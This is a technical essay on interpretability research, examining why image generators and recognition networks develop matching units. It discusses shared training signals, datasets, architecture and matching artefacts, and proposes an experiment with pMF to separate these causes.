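Large generators and classifiers are usually trained on different images, which makes their results hard to compare. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) compares models of similar size and design, all trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy for the largest models.

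| Model | Type | Ordinary photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches | Gaussian noise | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Discriminative | 82.7% | 48.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 34.5% |
| DiT | Diffusion | 77.2% | 40.2% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 15.3% |
| SiT | Diffusion | 69.7% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 31.1% | 10.4% |
| SiT with REPA | Diffusion | 73.3% | 29.6% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 16.9% |
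| RandAR | Autoregressive | 81.3% | 53.0% | 45.9% | 65.2% | 23.3% |

The diffusion models are not generally more robust. DiT beats DINOv2 by about one point on sketches and half a point on noisy images, but is well behind on the other tests. Training with REPA improved SiT on all five tests, but it still trails DINOv2 on each.

RandAR does better than DINOv2 on three of the five tests, but its accuracy depends on how researchers obtain an answer from it. It can predict the pieces of an image in any order. A smaller version reached 67.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs with one random order and 76.9% when researchers averaged over 20 orders, without any change to the network or its units.

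Generative classifiers can also rely more on the background than discriminative models do, the opposite of what the bird experiment suggests. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder. With a conflicting texture in the background, Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 72.4%, while OpenCLIP's fell from 97.5% to 90.1%. These were large models trained on captioned pictures, without the artificial link between birds and backgrounds, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

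Fathi and colleagues attribute the problem to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over the whole image. Suppose an object covers 10% of a picture and the correct label lowers the error there by 0.05. If a wrong label lowers the error on the other 90% by 0.006, the classifier chooses the wrong label, because 0.9 × 0.006 is more than 0.1 × 0.05. The denoising network may represent the object well, but the object contributes too little to the total error to determine the label.

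Large objects can have the same effect. In one test, the models had to choose between a correct caption and one that was wrong about a single object. When that object was the largest in the picture, Stable Diffusion chose correctly 95.3% of the time and OpenCLIP 99.7%. When it was a smaller object, they scored 58.5% and 76.8%, where random guessing would score 50%.

Stable Diffusion mixed up the colours of objects less often than OpenCLIP did. Given a picture of two fruits, it assigned one fruit the other's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) likewise found that results varied with the task. Diffusion classifiers showed some understanding of where objects are but not of how many there are. The paper also found that what these models can generate differs from what they can recognise, even though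 the same network does both.

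## Why models with opposite objectives end up with the same units

*Rosetta Neurons* draws a conclusion about the world from its matches: some visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world", so different networks learn them whatever their task or design. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Generators and recognition models have opposite objectives.
2. Their training runs are independent.
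3. Their units match more often than chance would allow.
4. So the matches come from something the models have in common, which is the structure of the visual world.

This is an argument by elimination. If two students give the same unusual answer in an exam, we can attribute the agreement to the subject itself only after checking that they didn't copy from each other or learn from the same faulty textbook. The third premise is fairly well supported for the newer models, since Dravid and colleagues found very few matches after shuffling positions, but the first two are weaker than they look.

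### How opposite the objectives are

By Bayes' rule, a perfect generator would hold enough information to classify images, though a trained one doesn't necessarily use it that way. Many generators in the matching studies are even closer to classifiers because they take a category label as input. BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL and pMF all learn to generate images of a given ImageNet class, and the ResNet50 classifier learns from the same thousand labels.

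In a GAN, the label changes the discriminator's job. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities of its input among real and generated examples. If the input is an image x with its label y, the log-odds of "real" split into two terms:

log [p(x, y)/q(x, y)] = log [p(x)/q(x)] + log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)]

The first term measures how realistic the picture is. The second contains p(y|x), which is what a classifier models. Suppose 90% of the real pictures that look like x have the label "briard", but only 30% of the generated ones do. The second term is then log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "real". An ideal discriminator therefore has to solve the classifier's problem as part of its own, and the generator learns from that discriminator's gradients. In practice, discriminators only approximate this ideal.

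pMF overlaps with recognition in another way. When Dravid and colleagues record its neurons, its input is pure noise, but in training it also receives photographs mixed with noise and has to recover the clean image. The same neurons do both jobs. A neuron that learned to detect a snout in a noisy photograph could stay active when the network draws a snout from pure noise, and its match with a snout neuron in an encoder would then be much less surprising.

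The Progressive GANs and the StyleGAN2 models trained on LSUN fit the first premise best, because they take no labels and never receive an image as input. But they learn only through a discriminator.

A tree unit might therefore form in the discriminator first and lead to one in the generator. Neither matching study compared a generator with its own discriminator. Comparing the two at several points during training would show which network forms the unit first.

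### Recognition networks in the training of generators

The independence premise fails outright for StyleGAN-XL. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, set out to train a StyleGAN on all of ImageNet, where earlier versions had produced poor pictures. They used pretrained recognition networks in three places:

- The discriminators never receive pixels. Two frozen networks, a convolutional EfficientNet and a DeiT transformer, turn each image into features, and eight small discriminators judge those features.
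- The generator's class input starts from EfficientNet features averaged over the photographs in each ImageNet class.
- A third network, a smaller DeiT, classifies each generated picture, and the generator's loss rises when that classifier gives a low probability to the requested class.

Sauer and colleagues added these changes one at a time. The table gives results after a short training run at 128 by 128 pixels. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels vary from picture to picture.

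| Version (each adds to the one above) | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 53.57 | 15.30 |
| Discriminators on EfficientNet features, smaller random input | 22.98 | 57.62 |
| Pretrained class input | 20.91 | 35.79 |
| Gradual increase in resolution | 19.51 | 35.74 |
| DeiT features as well | 12.43 | 56.72 |
| Classifier loss | 12.24 | 86.21 |

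Most of the improvement in the distance came with the two steps that added pretrained features for the discriminators. Both scores rely on a pretrained classifier, so the gains might only show that the pictures suit classifiers. To check, Sauer and colleagues also computed the distance with a randomly initialised network. At 256 by 256 pixels, the finished StyleGAN-XL scored 7.06 on this measure and BigGAN scored 75.24, so the advantage doesn't depend on measuring with a trained classifier.

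None of the five recognition models in *Rosetta Neurons* was used to train StyleGAN-XL. But EfficientNet was, and like ResNet50, it is a convolutional network trained to classify images. A StyleGAN-XL unit could therefore match a ResNet50 unit because both classifiers learned the same concept and the generator learned it from EfficientNet.

pMF has a similar problem on a smaller scale. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* adds a perceptual loss to the usual squared error:

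total loss = pMF loss + λ · perceptual loss

The perceptual loss runs the predicted picture and the original photograph through a recognition network and penalises differences between their features. With squared error alone, the smallest pMF reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 9.56. Adding a loss based on the VGG classifier lowered it to 5.62, and adding another based on ConvNeXt-V2, also a recognition network, lowered it to 3.53.

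The developers apply this loss only when the input is not too noisy, because the predictions are otherwise too blurry to compare. The loss therefore never acts directly on pictures made from pure noise, where Dravid and colleagues record the neurons. It still shapes those neurons, because the model uses the same weights at every noise level.

The one-step version of Sana also learned from a discriminator. According to *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026), the model combines adversarial training with consistency distillation, which teaches a fast model to reproduce the results of a slower one. *Image-Free Timestep Distillation via Continuous-Time Consistency with Trajectory-Sampled Pairs* (2025) describes two forms of adversarial distillation. One works on pixels with pretrained perceptual encoders, and the other works on compressed images to save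 computation. If Sana's training resembled the first, a separately trained recognition network helped shape the model.

Models can also come to share units through image compression. Sana generates compressed images, and the networks that compress images for such models are usually trained with a perceptual loss too. Whether Flux.2 counts as independent depends on how Black Forest Labs trained its compression network and distilled the model.

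| Generator | Recognition network in training | Label or text as input | Null control for its matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | Its own discriminator, trained from scratch | None | No unit-to-unit matching |
| StyleGAN2 | Its own discriminator, trained from scratch | None | No |
| BigGAN | Its own discriminator, trained from scratch | ImageNet label | No |
| StyleGAN-XL | Discriminators on two pretrained networks, plus a pretrained classifier | ImageNet label | No |
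| pMF | Perceptual losses from two pretrained networks | ImageNet label | Yes |
| Sana, one-step | A discriminator | Text | Yes |

The most independent generators and the best statistics thus come from different studies. StyleGAN2 was trained without pretrained networks, but nobody reported how many of its matches would occur by chance. Null controls are available for the matches in pMF, which learned partly from two recognition networks. Running the 2026 controls on the StyleGAN2 models would supply much of the missing evidence without training a new generator.

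A recognition network's influence explains shared concepts more easily than shared units. StyleGAN-XL mixes the pretrained networks' channels with fixed random convolutions before passing them to the discriminators, so no discriminator input corresponds to a single pretrained unit. pMF's perceptual losses depend only on the predicted image. As with REPA, rotating a layer inside the generator and undoing the rotation in the next layer would leave all these losses unchanged, so they cannot explain why a concept lines up with one neuron.

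### Common photographs and common designs

Networks trained on the same dataset, as most of those in *Rosetta Neurons* were, can learn the same quirks from it. One living room generator had a unit for the white letterbox bars on some of its images. If a classifier trained on the same photographs also formed a unit for the bars, the match would be real, repeatable and far above chance, but it would reflect only how the photographs had been formatted.

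Other quirks are harder to remove by changing the dataset. Photographers tend to centre their subject, hold the camera level and wait for decent light. A unit that depends on these habits could match across almost any two sets of photographs, even though it reflects how people take pictures rather than what trees or dogs are like. *Rosetta Neurons* also describes its shared representations as "dictated by the data", a weaker claim than the one about the natural world and much easier to defend.

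The best evidence that shared training data is not the whole explanation comes from generators trained on other datasets, such as the cat and horse generators. In its appendix, *Rosetta Neurons* also matches DINO-ViT with a StyleGAN3 trained on high-resolution photographs of faces, using 1,000 images, and edits a real photograph with the matches. DINO-ViT was trained on ImageNet, which contains many people but has no category for faces. The appendix doesn't report the number of matches, so the result shows that models trained on different data share some units, but not how many.

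Other evidence for structure in images doesn't depend on matching units. A pMF network for 256 by 256 images has to output 768 numbers for each patch. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) is 9.56 when it outputs the picture and 164.89 when it outputs the average velocity, which contains noise. For 64 by 64 images, with only 48 numbers per patch, the two versions do almost equally well (3.80 and 3.82). The developers explain that pictures vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow, while noise varies in every possible way. Sauer and colleagues cite an estimate that ImageNet has about 40 dimensions of variation, and cut their generator's random input from 512 numbers to 64.

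Any network could use this regularity, whether it generates images or recognises them. But the small number of dimensions doesn't determine which axes a network uses. If forty numbers describe a photograph, each could measure one property, such as the amount of tree or the direction of the light, or each could measure a mixture of these properties.

The design of the networks is probably also part of the explanation. All the generators and recognition models in these studies apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, which, as Elhage and colleagues argue, encourages features to line up with units. The designs don't seem to need more in common than this, since convolutional GANs have units that match units in transformers. Design alone doesn't explain the matches, because untrained networks yield very few. The remaining explanation is that the images determine which features are worth learning,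 and the nonlinearity encourages the network to give some of them their own units.

Even then, the images alone can't fully determine which features the networks share. In the capacity model of Dravid and colleagues, a feature's importance reflects how often it occurs, how well it predicts other things and how relevant it is to the task. Only frequency and predictive value could be properties of the images alone, and what a feature has to predict still depends on the training objective.

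Model size also affects which features two networks share. In the Pythia family of language models, all trained on the same mixture and amount of text, the shared neurons shifted towards code and mathematics as the models grew. After finding that DINOv3 didn't follow the usual trend, Dravid and colleagues concluded that the growth in shared neurons depends on data, architecture, optimisation and training objective together.

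### Matching on the generator's own pictures

Both matching studies use pictures that the generator makes, so the generator's units help cause the pixels that the encoder's units respond to. Two recognition models looking at the same photograph wouldn't have this link. A match therefore means that the generator has a control, or at least a reliable correlate, for something the encoder detects. A match is more informative when the thing detected is a snout than when it is a colour.

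Labels create a further problem for the 2026 study. Dravid and colleagues generated equal numbers of pictures for each of the thousand ImageNet classes. The covariance of two neurons over such a set has two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within classes + covariance of the class averages

Suppose a neuron in the generator and a neuron in the encoder each get half their variance from differences between classes. If their class averages correlate at 0.9 and the neurons are unrelated within every class, their overall correlation is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which might well be the highest either has with any neuron in the other model. But the generator received the class as an input, so its neuron may only be passing on the label "dog", while the encoder's neuron has to recognise dogs in the picture. The match would then depend on a list of categories that people wrote.

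*Rosetta Neurons* avoids this in its single-class dictionaries, because every picture of a briard has the same label. Its matches for noses and tongues must come from differences between pictures of one breed, or between places in those pictures. Subtracting each neuron's average activation for each class before computing correlations could apply the same check to the 2026 models. Also subtracting its average at each image position would remove matches that come only from position.

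The comparison of real and generated images doesn't address the label problem, because neither of the two encoders it matched received the class as an input.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) proposed a much more general version of the argument that shared representations reflect a shared world. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained on different data, tasks and even kinds of input increasingly represent the same things as similar because they are all approaching one statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know objects only by their shadows, which here stand for pictures and texts.

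The hypothesis has three proposed causes of convergence:

- Every task that a network must solve rules out some representations, so a network that solves many tasks has few left to choose from.
- Larger networks can come closer to the best representation, and so closer to each other.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may get stronger with size, so that two networks choose the same one among the many that would fit.

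The first cause may explain why models with opposite objectives share units. Drawing a complete picture and matching pictures to millions of captions are both demanding tasks, and a representation good enough for one may have much of what the other requires. If so, networks trained on narrow tasks should have less in common. This fits the earlier dissections, in which networks trained on tasks such as jigsaw puzzles had few object units.

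However, no single representation is likely to be best for every task. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the encoders that helped generators most were often not the best at classification, so generators and classifiers seem to benefit from somewhat different properties. The hypothesis could still hold for the part of the representation that both tasks need.

The second cause fits the findings that larger diffusion transformers agree more with DINOv2 and that larger networks have more matching neurons. But the share of neurons that match falls with size, and it would rise if networks converged neuron by neuron. The hypothesis can still hold because it concerns the similarities between inputs, which don't depend on single neurons.

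The third cause can explain shared units only if the preference for simple solutions extends to the choice of axes. Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four AlexNets that differed only in their random seed, and most units in the deeper layers had no close counterpart in the other networks. This suggests that the preference often doesn't extend to the axes.

A different objection concerns measurement. Some similarity scores rise with the width of a network even when there is nothing to find. CKA, a relative of the CKNNA score used with REPA, compares the similarities of all pairs of images and, in its simplest form, also pairs each image with itself. If two networks produce independent random activations, each with p units, then over n images the expected score is roughly

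p/(p + n + 1)

With 1,000 images, the score is about 0.09 for 100 units and 0.50 for 1,000 units, even though the networks share nothing in either case. The score rises because, in a wide layer of either network, each random activation vector is far more similar to itself than to any other.

Leaving out the comparison of each image with itself removes most of the bias. Researchers can also shuffle the images for one of the networks and recompute the score as a baseline. To test whether larger models agree more, they should recalibrate the score this way at every size, for the same reason that a count of matching neurons needs a null control. The objection affects how much convergence there is to explain, but doesn't show that there is none.

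### Five explanations compared

The explanations in the table are compatible with each other, and different matches may have different causes.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the visual world | Generators trained on cats, horses and faces have units that match networks trained on ImageNet; pMF can output pictures but not noisy velocities | It doesn't explain why single units represent the concepts; networks that differ only in their seed often lack matching units |
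| Common data | Most models in the 2023 study learned from ImageNet; a generator formed a unit for letterbox bars | Some matches survive a change of collection, although all the collections consist of photographs |
| Common architecture | Every network applies its nonlinearity unit by unit; rotating a trained layer removes most of its concept detectors | Untrained networks have few matches; convolutional GANs match transformers |
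| Recognition signal in generator training | StyleGAN-XL and pMF learned with pretrained recognition networks; every GAN learns through a discriminator | StyleGAN2 has matches without any pretrained network; the losses don't favour particular units in the generator |
| Matching artefact | Mutual nearest neighbours always exist; labels and positions can raise correlations; the 2023 study had no null control | Shuffling positions removes nearly all matches in the 2026 study; matches found on cats also transferred the poses of dogs |

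A matching artefact probably doesn't explain most of the 2026 matches, though labels and position could explain some. Of the possible explanations, existing experiments test the recognition signal least. It can't be the full explanation, given StyleGAN2, but without that signal pMF could share considerably fewer neurons with encoders.

The evidence best supports the modest claim that images contain regularities that very different training methods pick up, and that some of these end up in single units in both generative and discriminative models. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the visual world alone determines which units form.

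### An experiment that would separate them

Nobody can retrain StyleGAN-XL or Flux.2 twenty times to vary one factor at a time, but the smallest pMF has only 118 million parameters. Its developers have already trained it with and without perceptual losses. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Divide ImageNet into two halves with no photographs in common. In one half, paint a small artificial marker, such as a ring with an unusual pattern of stripes, at a random place on 5% of the photographs.
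2. Train pMF on the marked half, once with squared error only and once with the perceptual losses.
3. Train encoders from scratch, without labels or pretrained networks, on the marked half, on the unmarked half, and on footage from cameras that nobody aimed, such as those on vehicles. Use a transformer and a convolutional network for each.
4. Search for matching units after subtracting class and position averages, and compare the counts with those from shuffled images.
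5. Repeat everything with several random seeds.

If perceptual losses cause many of the matches, the version of pMF trained without them should have far fewer. If similar architecture matters, pMF should match the transformers better than the convolutional networks. If the matches depend on training both models on the same image collection, there should be fewer when the encoder is trained on the other half of ImageNet. Matches that depend on photographers' habits should disappear when vehicle footage replaces the photographs.

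The marker tests whether the images themselves determine the units, because it appears in no natural scene and neither VGG nor ConvNeXt-V2 learned it as a category. If both networks form a unit for the marker, and the two units match only when both networks trained on marked photographs, then adding a regularity to the data was enough to create a shared unit. In a further test, researchers could always place the ring marker beside a coloured square. If the networks then shared a single unit for the pair, but formed separate units when the two shapes appeared independently, this would show that the statistics of the images also influence the boundaries between concepts.

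Without the perceptual losses, pMF makes worse pictures, which could reduce the number of matches. An experiment could control for this by comparing the version trained without these losses with an earlier checkpoint of the version trained with them, chosen to have about the same Fréchet Inception Distance. It could also give both versions the same real photographs with a fixed amount of noise.

The second method would also allow a direct comparison of two generators, which was impossible with GANs. Suppose pMF and an encoder share 10% of their neurons. If two pMF networks with different seeds shared 12%, the opposite objectives of pMF and the encoder would make little difference. If the two generators shared 40%, the objectives would matter a great deal, and the 10% would be the neurons that are still shared when the task changes. Matching takes little compute. For networks of about 100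 million parameters, Dravid and colleagues needed around half an hour on eight GPUs per pair. Training the networks would take most of the compute.
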